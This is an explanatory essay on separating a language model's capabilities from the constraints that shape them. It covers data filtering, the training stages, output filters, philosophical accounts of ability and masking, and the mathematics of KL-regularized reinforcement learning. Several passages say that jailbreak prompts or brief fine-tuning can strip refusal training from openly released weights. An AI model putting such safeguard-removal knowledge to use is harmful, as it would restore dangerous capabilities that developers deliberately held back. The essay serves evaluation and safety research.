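# Separating the emergence of capabilities in AI systems from the constraints that shape them

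## How a model gets its capabilities and its constraints

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers choose a network and a training procedure, train the network on an enormous amount of text, and find out afterwards what it can do. They don't write the rules it uses to translate French or balance a chemical equation. They also restrict and steer the model's behaviour by leaving some text out of the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, and adding filters around it once people are using it. A chatbot's behaviour results from both what the model learned and how developers restricted it, and it is often hard to tell from the behaviour alone which of the two is responsible for what.

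Suppose someone asks a model how to make a toxic compound and gets no useful answer. The model may never have learned the chemistry, or it may know the chemistry but refuse because its developers trained it to refuse such questions. It may also have written a correct answer that a separate program blocked before it reached the user. Recording only whether a correct answer came back gives all three cases the same score of zero. The wording of the reply is of limited help, because a filter can replace the answer with a stock refusal, and because developers also train models to decline when they don't know. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, marks replies on one of its tests of factual knowledge as right, wrong or declined. This is more informative than marking them only right or wrong, but "declined" alone doesn't show whether the model was unable or unwilling to answer.

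These causes enter at different points in the making of a model.

### From raw text to a base model

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developers start by gathering text from across the internet, removing duplicates and filtering for harmful content, which can include dangerous knowledge. Filtering is the earliest constraint, applied before the model exists. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to score documents for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed those above a threshold and trained new models on the rest. This lowered scores on weapons-related questions and left general ability roughly unchanged. A developer could use this method to deliberately produce the model in the chemistry example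 that lacks the relevant knowledge. That gap would look much like the one in a model whose training text happened not to cover the subject.

Then comes pretraining. The network starts out with random numbers as its parameters, written $\theta$, and training adjusts them to raise

$$\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

the log-probability that the network gives to each token $x_t$ of the training text, given the tokens before it. Nothing in the formula mentions chemistry. But predicting the next line of a chemistry textbook goes better with some chemistry, and over trillions of tokens a great deal of this sort of thing accumulates. The result is a base model. Most of the work goes into it: Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, released with all its data and intermediate versions, for which pretraining ran to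 as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger model, about 47 of the 56 days of training went on the base model and about 9 on everything after it.

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes a base model as treating an instruction as text to complete, so it might follow the chemistry question with another exam question instead of an answer. Its responses don't show everything it can do, even though nobody has trained it to refuse anything.

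Many developers now follow pretraining with mid-training, a term that has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. Such a phase typically mixes general text with more specialised data (code, mathematics, text in the form of instructions), and is usually shorter than pretraining and longer than the fine-tuning that follows. Its purpose is to improve the model's capabilities. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, list mathematics, coding, reasoning and the handling of long inputs as abilities that developers use it to strengthen.

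Mid-training makes the base model a less clean baseline for measuring the effects of post-training. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and thinking traces (reasoning written out before an answer) in Olmo 3's 100 billion mid-training tokens. They say they did this to prepare the model for post-training. The base model had therefore already seen many instructions and answers before post-training began.

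### Post-training

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect example requests with good responses and continue next-token training on the responses. *Controllable AI* (2026) states the common view that this teaches little new raw capability and mainly draws out and formats what the base model already has. According to a stronger version of this view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, nearly all of a model's knowledge and capability comes from pretraining.

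*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) points out that the common view overlooks where the example responses come from, which the training objective doesn't specify. If people wrote them to show a polite tone, the model probably learns that tone. If a stronger model or a long search produced them, they may contain behaviour that the model in training would never have come up with. This second kind of fine-tuning is common and is called distillation. It took as few as 1,000 examples in some of the work covered by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Perhaps a thousand good examples can teach a lot, or perhaps so few are enough because the model already had most of the ability.

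Supervised fine-tuning is also a natural stage for teaching a model to refuse. A model trained on enough examples of dangerous requests followed by polite refusals will respond to a dangerous chemistry question the same way.

In many pipelines, preference training comes next. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses. Developers train a second network (the reward model) to predict those judgements, then adjust the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Direct preference optimization needs less compute because it skips the reward model and trains on the comparisons themselves. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, calls what a model gets from preference training "taste". The model can learn to be brief, for example, or to be cautious about poisons. Preference training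 may also improve capability. Ettinger and colleagues report gains for their reasoning model at every stage of post-training, and they credit their preference data with extending its reasoning beyond what supervised fine-tuning alone could provide.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, for example by testing code or verifying a sum, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) justifies this method on the grounds that it avoids the noise of a separate reward model.

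It is much harder to say whether this stage adds capability. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with better mathematical reasoning and tool use, as well as closer alignment with human preferences. *What Broke & Why* calls it "a sculptor, not a source", arguing that training cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. That is nearly a truism for a single update, but the argument is weaker over thousands of updates. Each update changes which attempts the model makes next, so the model may eventually make attempts that the original model would practically never have produced.

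In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, argues that post-training mainly draws out abilities the base model already has. Lambert's evidence is that in mathematics, reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can beat training on millions of supervised examples, which makes sense if the skill was latent in the base model. The argument is reasonable, but the number of problems understates the amount of training, since the model can attempt each one many times. One Olmo 3 run continued for another 21 days on 224 processors and kept improving the model. Lambert also grants that post-training can teach new skills, and that the hard part is knowing when a skill is entirely new.

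Outsiders rarely know what data went into the base model. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the leading open research on verifiable rewards starts from models with undisclosed pretraining and mid-training data. If that data contained the test questions, even spurious rewards can work as well as true ones, and the improvement looks more like recall than learning to reason.

### The system around the model

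People use a system that contains a model. GPT-5 is a model; ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Developers can alter the system substantially without changing the model's parameters.

The lightest tool for constraining a model is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Anthropic tested how often Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view when it answered political requests. The model did so 41.4% of the time with no added instructions, and 60.2% of the time on the company's own website, where a system prompt directs it to engage even-handedly. This kind of instruction constrains the model in the sense that it directs the model to do more of something it could already do.

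Automated filters are a blunter constraint. Anthropic treats Sonnet 5.5 as able to give significant help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make known chemical or biological weapons, so it deploys the model behind filters designed to detect and block such attempts. This is a real counterpart to the blocked answer in the chemistry example, and here the developer itself acts on the assumption that the model has the capability.

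Deployment can add capabilities as well as restrict them. A model that never learned the chemistry may find it with a web search. Developers also build software around models that lets them plan and use tools, which can turn a model that only answers questions into a system that carries out long tasks.

The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers as layering safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring, so that one failure does less harm. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the diagnosis harder, because several of the possible causes in the chemistry example can apply at once. With the filter switched off, the model may still refuse the question, and if someone gets past the refusal, the model may not know the answer.

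The order of the training stages is a poor guide to which ones add capabilities and which add constraints. Data filtering constrains the model even though it comes first, and reinforcement learning may add capabilities late in training. Supervised fine-tuning can do either, depending on the examples.

### Capability, disposition and emergence

A *capability* is something a model can do reliably under suitable conditions, whether or not it does so by default. This definition depends heavily on which conditions count as suitable, and Harding and Sharadin (2024) treat the notion of a capability as a philosophical problem in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* A capability that doesn't show under ordinary prompting is *latent*. A *constraint* is anything that restricts or directs what a model learns or shows, from a filter on the training data to a filter on the output.

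A *disposition* is what a model tends to do. Anthropic reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of a set of harmful coding requests, compared with 66.6% for Haiku 4.5. These figures measure a disposition and don't show how well either model could write malware. Alignment is also a disposition, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as a propensity to use capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms.

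*Elicitation* brings out a capability that the model already has, and *creation* gives it a new one. To make this distinction usable, Li and Liu define *accessible support* as the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling and search. Training counts as elicitation if it makes behaviours within the set more likely, and as creation if it changes the set. The word "practically" is needed because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any string of tokens, including a correct synthesis route, so without that limit nothing would count as creation. Whether training counts as elicitation or creation therefore depends on the budget.

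*Emergence* has two senses, and discussions of it use both without always separating them. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, takes the broader sense from the study of complex systems, where behaviour of the whole is emergent if it is hard to work out from the parts. Every ability of a neural network is emergent in this sense, since people design only the network's basic structure and its training algorithm. The narrower sense covers abilities that appear suddenly and unpredictably as models grow. Three-digit addition is a much-cited case, though researchers dispute how much of the jump comes from all-or-nothing scoring. It is clearer to use "emergence" for the appearance of a capability during training or with scale, at any speed, and "sudden emergence" for a jump.

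### Asking the same question a thousand times

Accessible support needs some way of finding out what a model can produce but seldom does. The usual one is to sample many answers to the same question. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $k$ are wrong with probability $(1-p)^k$, and so

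$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a model has a probability $p = 0.001$ of solving a problem on each attempt, a single attempt almost always fails, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 10%. With $k = 1000$ attempts, the chance is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. A model that almost always fails on one attempt can therefore still find the right answer over many attempts. If training then raises $p$ to 0.5, the success rate on single attempts rises from 0.1% to 50%, even though the model could already produce the answer before that training.

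The formula applies to one question at a time. If half the questions on a test have $p = 0$ and the other half have $p = 0.002$, the average $p$ is still 0.001, but the average pass@1000 is about 43%, because no amount of sampling helps with the first half.

A high pass@k also doesn't always indicate ability. Random guessing on a four-option question has a 25% chance of success on one try and a 94% chance of at least one success in ten. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) accounts for lucky guesses by setting two thresholds on the probability of success. A model counts as effectively unable to do a task below the lower threshold, which is close to zero, and as reliably able to do it above the higher one. For the many tasks in between, the model's usefulness depends largely on whether a person or program can recognise the right answer. A program can pick the one working piece of code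 out of a thousand, but a novice gains little from a thousand synthesis routes if only one is correct.

### Who needs to know

Evaluators need to distinguish capabilities from constraints because a test of a finished system measures its safeguards along with its model. CSET warns that evaluations can generally show that a capability is present, but not that it is absent. Developers need the distinction to decide how to improve a model and which safeguards it needs, as with Anthropic's filters. A model that lacks the chemistry knowledge to help a student needs more or better data, while one that has the knowledge but refuses to help needs different post-training.

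The stakes are highest for developers who release a model's weights, its trained parameters, for anyone to download, because they cannot recall them. The download doesn't include output filters that run on the developer's servers. Kyle O'Brien, who worked on a study of data filtering by EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, argues that refusal training is little better, because the unsafe knowledge stays in the weights and bad actors can easily remove the refusals by fine-tuning. The remaining safeguard is to release a model that lacks the unsafe knowledge. Chen and colleagues left for later work the question of how much of that knowledge an attacker could restore by further training.

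## What it means to have a capability that a constraint hides

If a clever prompt gets a synthesis route out of a model that normally refuses to give one, the model could evidently already produce it, unless the prompt contained the route, in which case the output shows only that the model can copy. So a capability can't be just anything a model does under some conditions. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin try to state exactly what else is required, drawing on a long philosophical debate about human abilities.

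### Succeeding if it tried

One proposal is that a model can do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". Its proponents want an account of capability to meet three conditions. The account should require reliability, because a program that picks every token at random could produce any text by luck but has almost no abilities. It should separate having an ability from showing it, because performance varies with the prompt and the ability presumably doesn't. And it should not count success by coincidence.

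The last condition rules out the simpler view that a model can do X if it reliably does X under some conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most machine learning researchers hold this view. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer without doing any addition. Memorised test questions cause the same problem in practice. GPT-4 had largely memorised one well-known set of cause-and-effect pairs, so a high score on that set was poor evidence that it could reason about causes.

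Harding and Sharadin use "trying" in a thin sense that doesn't require a will. A model tries to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is "directed at" doing X. Their behavioural test is whether the output changes when the input changes in a way that matters to X, and stays the same when the input changes in a way that doesn't. A model that is adding will give a new answer when 24 replaces 23, and the same answer when "the sum of 23 and 34" replaces "23 + 34". The model instructed to output 57 fails the test because it still outputs 57 when the numbers change. A model can try to do X and fail, since the test doesn't require the output to be correct.

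This helps with the chemistry question. A stock refusal stays the same when the user names a different toxic compound, so the refusing model isn't trying to describe a synthesis. A model that never learned the chemistry but answers anyway will probably name different reagents for different compounds, which is some evidence that it is trying and failing. Leaving lucky accidents aside, the chance that a user gets a correct answer is then a product of three factors:

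$$P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{succeeds} \mid \text{tries}) \times P(\text{passes the filter} \mid \text{succeeds}).$$

Harding and Sharadin hold that a model has a capability if the middle factor, its success rate when it makes an attempt, is high under at least one set of conditions. Suppose two models have no filter. One attempts 2% of the questions and gets 90% of those attempts right, while the other attempts 90% and gets 2% of those right. Both score 1.8% overall, but only the model that seldom tries plausibly has the capability.

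Harding and Sharadin recommend that evaluators collect answers under several sets of conditions, discard those that aren't attempts, and score the rest. This works well when the model makes many attempts, but a model that attempts only 2% of the questions may be attempting the easiest or most innocent ones, and Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions from a narrow range of attempts. A model trained to give convincing wrong answers is harder to assess, because it would change its answer with the compound and so look like a model that tries and fails. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone never fully settles which explanation is best, and that evaluators may have to look inside the network.

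### Where the model ends

Developers surround the network with a tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens), a rule for picking each next token, a system prompt, and filters. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its architecture and parameters. They treat everything else as background conditions, comparable to the lighting in a room where someone inspects a vase for forgery.

What counts as part of a model is largely a convention. Under one convention, a feature belongs to the model if it stays fixed across all evaluations of the model. Prompts and sampling methods fall outside the model because researchers constantly vary them. Software that chains many model calls together in complicated ways may amount to a new model.

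An output filter lies outside the model. Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect filter that blocks every harmful output of a given kind. The combined system lacks the harmful ability, but the model itself still has it in general and lacks it only in that deployment.

Refusal training is different because it changes the model's parameters. The claim that it "hid" a capability therefore compares two models, the one before training and the one after. Harding and Sharadin think the later model usually keeps what the earlier one could do. They point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback involves few parameter updates compared with earlier training, that the usual algorithms penalise large departures from the original model's outputs, that a little further fine-tuning easily undoes the effect, and that the right prompts get round it. In their terms, the training makes the model less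 likely to try but doesn't change its chance of success when it does. The ease of undoing the training is much better evidence than the small size of the change, because a small change to a network could still destroy a narrow skill.

Evaluators have begun to describe an AI system separately from the conditions under which it is tested. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ask for separate records of the system's identity (its architecture, parameters and version, and whether it is a fine-tuned variant) and its operating context (the access method, sampling settings, tools and computing budget). Someone who sees a score of zero on a weapons-related test could then at least check whether a filter was running.

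The boundary could reasonably include the software around a model, since that software can supply what the bare model lacks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which explicit reasoning and checking steps turned failed coordination in the card game Hanabi into reasonable play. The whole system matters when judging the damage a product could do. But a test of the whole system is a poor guide to which capabilities remain when someone removes a filter, and the narrower boundary is more useful for judging that.

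### Competence, performance and masks

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished *competence*, an underlying capacity, from *performance*, what someone does on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew the distinction in 1965, and the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should respect it. The distinction usually relies on the idea of knowledge, which many people hesitate to ascribe to a machine. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define the two terms without that idea. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

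Some critics argue that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models in only one direction, readily suspecting that a good score hides incompetence but seldom that a bad score hides competence. Yet the form of a test can be enough to produce a bad score. The critics cite work by Hu and Frank in which asking a model which of two sentences was better English often made its grammar look worse than comparing the probabilities it assigned to them. The question required the model to state a judgement about grammar as well as to have a sense of grammar.

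Limits on computation can also hide a capability. One experimental model can repeat an internal computation many times before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone making lamps from glow sticks in jars, who "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". With the same parameters, it favoured "jars" after few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

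These impediments are accidents of testing, while a refusal or a filter is deliberate. Philosophers use the term *masking* for both. A crystal glass stuffed with packing material is still fragile, but the packing masks its fragility by keeping it from breaking when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) contrasts this with a *fink*, which removes the disposition at the critical moment, as if the glass turned to steel just before the blow. A provider that handed every dangerous question to a weaker model would be doing something closer to finking than masking.

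In *On dispositional masks*, Turyn makes two points that apply well to AI models. First, the glass is fragile, but the object consisting of the glass and its bubble wrap is not. Harding and Sharadin draw the same distinction between a model and that model with a filter. Second, a mask can be imperfect. If the wrapping cuts the chance of breaking from 100% to 10%, it masks the glass's fragility even when the glass breaks. Otherwise nobody could know whether a glass was masked until they dropped it. By the same reasoning, one successful jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's refusals) doesn't show that the refusal training did nothing.

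The analogy is weaker when the constraint is in the weights, because bubble wrap is outside the glass and philosophers disagree about whether anything can have an internal mask. Turyn's theory doesn't depend on the answer, though to Turyn drunkenness seems to be a real case of an internal state that interferes with a person's capacities. Sungho Choi denies that internal masks exist. When a footballer drops the ball on the way to scoring, Choi would say that the player has an ability that succeeds only some of the time, and that nothing is interfering with it. A model that refuses could fit either description. Its network might contain the full ability and a separate part that holds it back, or training might simply have made correct answers less likely. If there is a separate part, disabling it should bring back answers on many subjects at once, including ones nobody retrained. Philosophy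 can't settle whether that would happen, because it is a prediction about the inside of the network.

### When trying is the thing a constraint prevents

The idea that being able to do something means doing it if one tries goes back to Hume and G. E. Moore, but most philosophers think its simple form is false. A good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses surely had the ability to make it. Harding and Sharadin avoid this objection by requiring reliable success over many attempts.

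Another objection is more serious for refusal training. In an example from Keith Lehrer, someone is so horrified by red sweets that they can't bring themselves to touch one. If they had chosen to take a sweet, they would have taken it, because they could only have chosen to if the horror had been absent. The conditional is true, yet the person can't take the sweet. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, discuss the parallel case of Betty, who is in a coma but whose arm would go up if she tried to raise it.

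Suppose that refusal training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech. Harding and Sharadin concede that most of us would say the training had removed the ability, although "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. They aren't sure that the conditional has a definite truth value when "trying" has so little meaning. They suggest a fix from Mandelkern and colleagues: to be able to do X, the model must have some action *practically available* to it such that, if it tried that action, it would do X. For a language model, they define an action's availability as the total probability of the outputs that would carry it out.

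Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, argues that this repair fails for people. On the accounts Kittle criticises, trying to do something is just acting, described in a way that leaves open whether the action succeeds. Asking whether someone can try therefore repeats the original question. If the added condition is a bad account of being able to try, the old counterexamples return. If it is a good account, it also serves as an account of ability in general, which makes the "if" clause unnecessary.

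Harding and Sharadin's notion of trying is less demanding than Kittle's, and one can at least measure the probability of an output without already knowing what a model is able to do. The dilemma still has some force, though. If the probability of an attempt determines what a model can attempt, one could drop the conditional and directly measure the probability of success within a given budget, which is close to Li and Liu's notion of accessible support. But the conditional also serves to exclude coincidences, and the probability of success alone doesn't distinguish a model that adds from one that repeats a number in its prompt.

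"Ability" can also be defined in more than one way. Vetter and Jaster hold that, in one important sense, an agent has an ability only if it can start the action, so an intact mechanism isn't enough. Kadri Vihvelin, whose view they criticise, allows both senses, and in some contexts would let us say that Betty is able to raise an arm but unable to try. For language models, it seems sensible to choose the definition according to who might want to use the capability. A member of the public using a chatbot can't change its weights, so if the model never tries to describe a synthesis, then for that person it can't describe one. Someone who has downloaded the weights can retrain the model until it does try, so for them an intact mechanism is enough for the model to have the ability.

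### Three places to draw the line

There are at least three ways to separate capabilities from constraints. One can go by training stage, attributing capabilities to pretraining and treating later training as determining which ones show. One can go by mechanism, as Li and Liu do, and ask whether training extended the model's practical reach. Or one can ask whether the capability returns when the constraint is removed, as evaluators do when they test for hidden capabilities.

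| Case | By training stage | By mechanism | By counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained to refuse | Present but hidden | Hidden, if correct answers became rarer but stayed within reach | Hidden, if a prompt or brief fine-tuning restores the answers |
| Model trained on filtered data | Absent | Absent, if the answers were never within reach | Unclear until someone specifies what "lifting" allows |
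| Reasoning model after reinforcement learning | Already in the base model | New only if training extended the model's reach | Nothing to lift; compare with the base model under better conditions |
| Model behind an output filter | No answer, since a filter isn't a training stage | Present | Hidden; switching off the filter settles it |

Even in the easy case of the output filter, going by training stage doesn't help. All three approaches can agree about the refusing model, which may be why people so often use refusal as the example. But it still matters how the constraint is lifted. A prompt that gets the answer leaves the parameters unchanged, so its success is direct evidence about the model being tested. Fine-tuning produces a different model, and Harding and Sharadin treat success after very little fine-tuning as only indirect evidence about the original.

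The counterfactual approach has trouble with filtered data. To lift a data filter, a developer would put the missing documents back and train again. The capability would presumably appear, but by that standard a model also has a "hidden" ability in every language that its developers left out of the training text. The test therefore needs a limit on how much lifting a constraint may add. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the computing power needed for fine-tuning could measure how hard a capability is to elicit. This measure is crude, because a little fine-tuning on a document that contains the synthesis route could teach the model that route. There is stronger evidence of a hidden capability if fine-tuning on some questions restores correct answers to other questions, whose answers the fine-tuning data didn't contain or imply.

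Gains from reinforcement learning are hard to classify under every approach. Sorting them by training stage would make them elicitation before anyone looked at the results. The counterfactual question needs rewording, because a base model that fails at hard mathematics has no obvious constraint to remove. The natural substitute is to ask whether the base model succeeds under better conditions, such as with a longer chain of reasoning or a thousand attempts. Harding and Sharadin count the sampling procedure among the background conditions, so a base model that finds the answer once in a thousand attempts might seem to have the capability. But if a checker with an answer key picks out the right answer, a good part of the success comes from the checker.

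Li and Liu's approach fits this case best, because it doesn't assume an answer from the type of training. When reinforcement learning keeps the model close to its starting point, they expect it mostly to make rare successes common. If training brings in search, tools or outside information, it may let the model complete a series of steps that ordinary sampling would almost never complete. They acknowledge that the verdict depends on the budget, the sampling method and how answers are judged, and that there is no single correct way to estimate a model's reach.

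Mechanism is the better guide to what a piece of training did. To find out what an attacker could recover, one needs a counterfactual that specifies the attacker's resources. Training stage is a first guess when nothing else is known.

### When a constraint is also a source of capability

A sceptic can object that this assumes capabilities and constraints are different things. Following instructions is a capability, but post-training makes a base model useful as an assistant by restricting it to continuations of a question that answer it. Refusal can also require a capability. To refuse a request for a poison and still help a doctor who asks about the antidote, a model has to tell the two requests apart, and a model that answers everything may never have learned to use that difference.

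Li and Liu argue that many forms of instruction following are behaviours that the base model already produces readily, and that post-training makes them stable. Similarly, on Harding and Sharadin's view of prompting, a few worked examples can get a model to attempt a task when it would otherwise have produced something else, which suggests that the task was already within its abilities. But whether post-training reveals an ability or creates it depends partly on how we describe the ability. A base model may well translate a sentence after seeing three translations. Responding to a bare request is different and more demanding, because the model must work out which of thousands of possible tasks the user wants and then do it. A base model may not do this reliably under any prompt. Post-training could create that ability without creating any of the skills it draws on.

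Sometimes suppression alone improves performance. Millière and Rathkopf describe small networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock). Such a network can form a general method for the task and still do badly on new sums, because answers it memorised earlier interfere. It does well only after later training removes those answers. Millière and Rathkopf count the ability to add as present before the removal, although the scores alone would suggest that the removal created it.

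The same training method can both constrain a model and give it new capabilities. Refusal training, for example, can make a model stop attempting chemical syntheses and also teach it to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. For a given task, we can still ask whether training changed how often the model tries or how often it succeeds when it tries. Instruction following is an exception, because a model that reliably tries to do what it is told already has most of what following instructions requires.

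## Theory: post-training as reweighting of what the base model can produce

Reinforcement learning is the hardest kind of post-training to classify, but a common version of it has an exact solution. When training rewards good answers and penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, the best possible result is given by a formula that contains only the reward, the size of the penalty and the model's initial probabilities. This is the main theoretical reason for thinking that post-training elicits capabilities rather than creating them. The mathematics is correct, but it supports a narrower conclusion than that.

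### Trading reward against change

Take a single prompt $x$. The reference model, which here is the base model, gives each complete answer $y$ the probability $p_0(y \mid x)$. The trained model gives it the probability $q(y \mid x)$, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for that answer. Training looks for the $q$ that maximises

$$J(q)=\sum_y q(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y q(y\mid x)\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}.$$

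The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's answers have moved from the reference model's. It is zero if nothing has changed and large if the trained model often gives answers that used to be very rare. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), training on human preferences and training on checkable answers share this objective and differ only in where the reward comes from.

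Li and Liu find the best $q$ with a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, which keeps the probabilities summing to 1. Leaving out the prompt to save space, they set the derivative for each answer to zero:

$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)}+1\right)-\lambda=0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)}=\frac{r(y)}{\beta}-1-\frac{\lambda}{\beta}.$$

The last two terms are the same for every answer. Taking exponentials turns them into a single constant, and the probabilities sum to 1 only if that constant is $1/Z$:

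$$q^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}p_0(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}.$$

A zero derivative alone doesn't prove that this is the maximum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves it is by rewriting the objective as $J(q)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so every other $q$ gives a lower $J(q)$.

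The ideal trained model's probability for each answer is the base model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. An answer with zero probability in the base model keeps zero probability whatever its reward. Two answers with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the base model, so if the base model solves an equation by factoring far more often than by completing the square, and both solutions earn the same reward, the ideal trained model does too.

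The formula is much older than language models. Physicists call it the Boltzmann distribution and use it to describe how a system spreads over its energy states. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory in the 2000s and concludes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the base model as a prior belief and $e^{r/\beta}$ as evidence. Strong evidence can make an unlikely answer likely, but an answer with zero probability under the prior stays at zero.

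### One in a thousand and one in a hundred million

Let the reward be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, and let $p$ be the base model's total probability of answering correctly. Training multiplies the weight of correct answers by $a=e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the weight of wrong ones alone, so the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of $a$. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, write the new probability as

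$$p'=\frac{pa}{1+p(a-1)}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The table shows the chance of a correct answer after training, for three starting points and three values of $\beta$.

| Base probability | $\beta=0.2$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 13% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 0.00001 | 0.15% | 18% | over 99.9% |
| 0.00000001 | 0.00015% | 0.02% | 83% |

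In the middle column, training multiplies each model's odds of success by the same factor. A model that solved a problem once in a thousand attempts now solves it almost every time, while a model that started at one in a hundred million still fails essentially always. Anyone who tested each model with one attempt before training and one after would think that the first had gained a new capability and that training had done nothing for the second.

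The penalty explains the difference. Moving from 0.1% to 96% adds about 6.4 units of KL divergence. At $\beta=0.1$, this lowers the objective by 0.64, which is less than the 0.96 gain in reward. Reaching 96% from one in a hundred million would add about 17.4 units, giving a penalty of 1.74, which is more than the maximum reward of 1.

Li and Liu point out that a smooth change in settings can produce an apparently sudden change in behaviour. In the top row, halving $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the success rate from 13% to 96%. A jump in scores after reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence of anything new in the model.

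### What a model can practically reach

A language model converts its internal scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which never outputs exactly zero. Its strict *support*, the set of answers with a probability above zero, therefore contains every string of tokens up to the length limit, including text the model could not know, such as tomorrow's newspaper. Accessible support avoids this by counting only the answers reachable within a budget. Li and Liu's budget includes limits on sampling, search, training and distance from the base model.

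Li and Liu picture accessible support as a landscape. Behaviours that a model produces readily lie in *basins*, rare ones lie in *tails*, and some lie behind *barriers*, because the model must take a series of unlikely steps to reach them. Li and Liu anticipate the objection that the physics is only decorative, and reply that the objective has the form of a free energy, with negative reward as the energy. They don't claim more than this, for example that training reaches a physical equilibrium.

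They use the landscape to divide post-training into four regimes. *Demonstration-covered elicitation* concerns behaviour that the base model already produces readily and that the training examples cover well. Much training in tone and format is probably of this kind. In this regime, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning should produce much the same behaviour, although one may need less data or be more stable.

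In *tail reweighting*, the base model succeeds rarely, for example once in a thousand attempts. Pass@k can provide evidence of this regime because it measures whether the base model succeeds when given many samples. Li and Liu think this regime is the easiest to mistake for creation because the benchmark gains can be so large.

*Barrier-crossing discovery* is needed when success depends on a long chain of error-prone steps. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. The whole proof would be right about once in a million attempts. If something checks each step as the model writes it, and the model retries until the step is right, the proof takes about 40 attempts at individual steps, on average. Search, step-by-step rewards and tools can all help in this way.

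Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a version of this for a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns. The model must produce the one correct answer, a sequence of $N$ tokens with $k$ options for each. If the reward comes only at the end and the base model does no better than guessing, the number of answers to check can grow like $k^N$. Rewarding each correct token reduces this to roughly $Nk$. With 10 options and 20 tokens, the two numbers are $10^{20}$ and 200, ignoring factors that both cases share. They also show that no algorithm can avoid the $k^N$ growth in the worst case. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) gives a related result that the base model's coverage of good answers sets a minimum running time for any algorithm in its framework.

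The boundary between a tail and a barrier is blurry. A proof that a model finds once in a million attempts is also a very rare answer, and with enough attempts it would belong to the tail. In practice, a barrier differs in having recognisable partial successes, which a training method can use.

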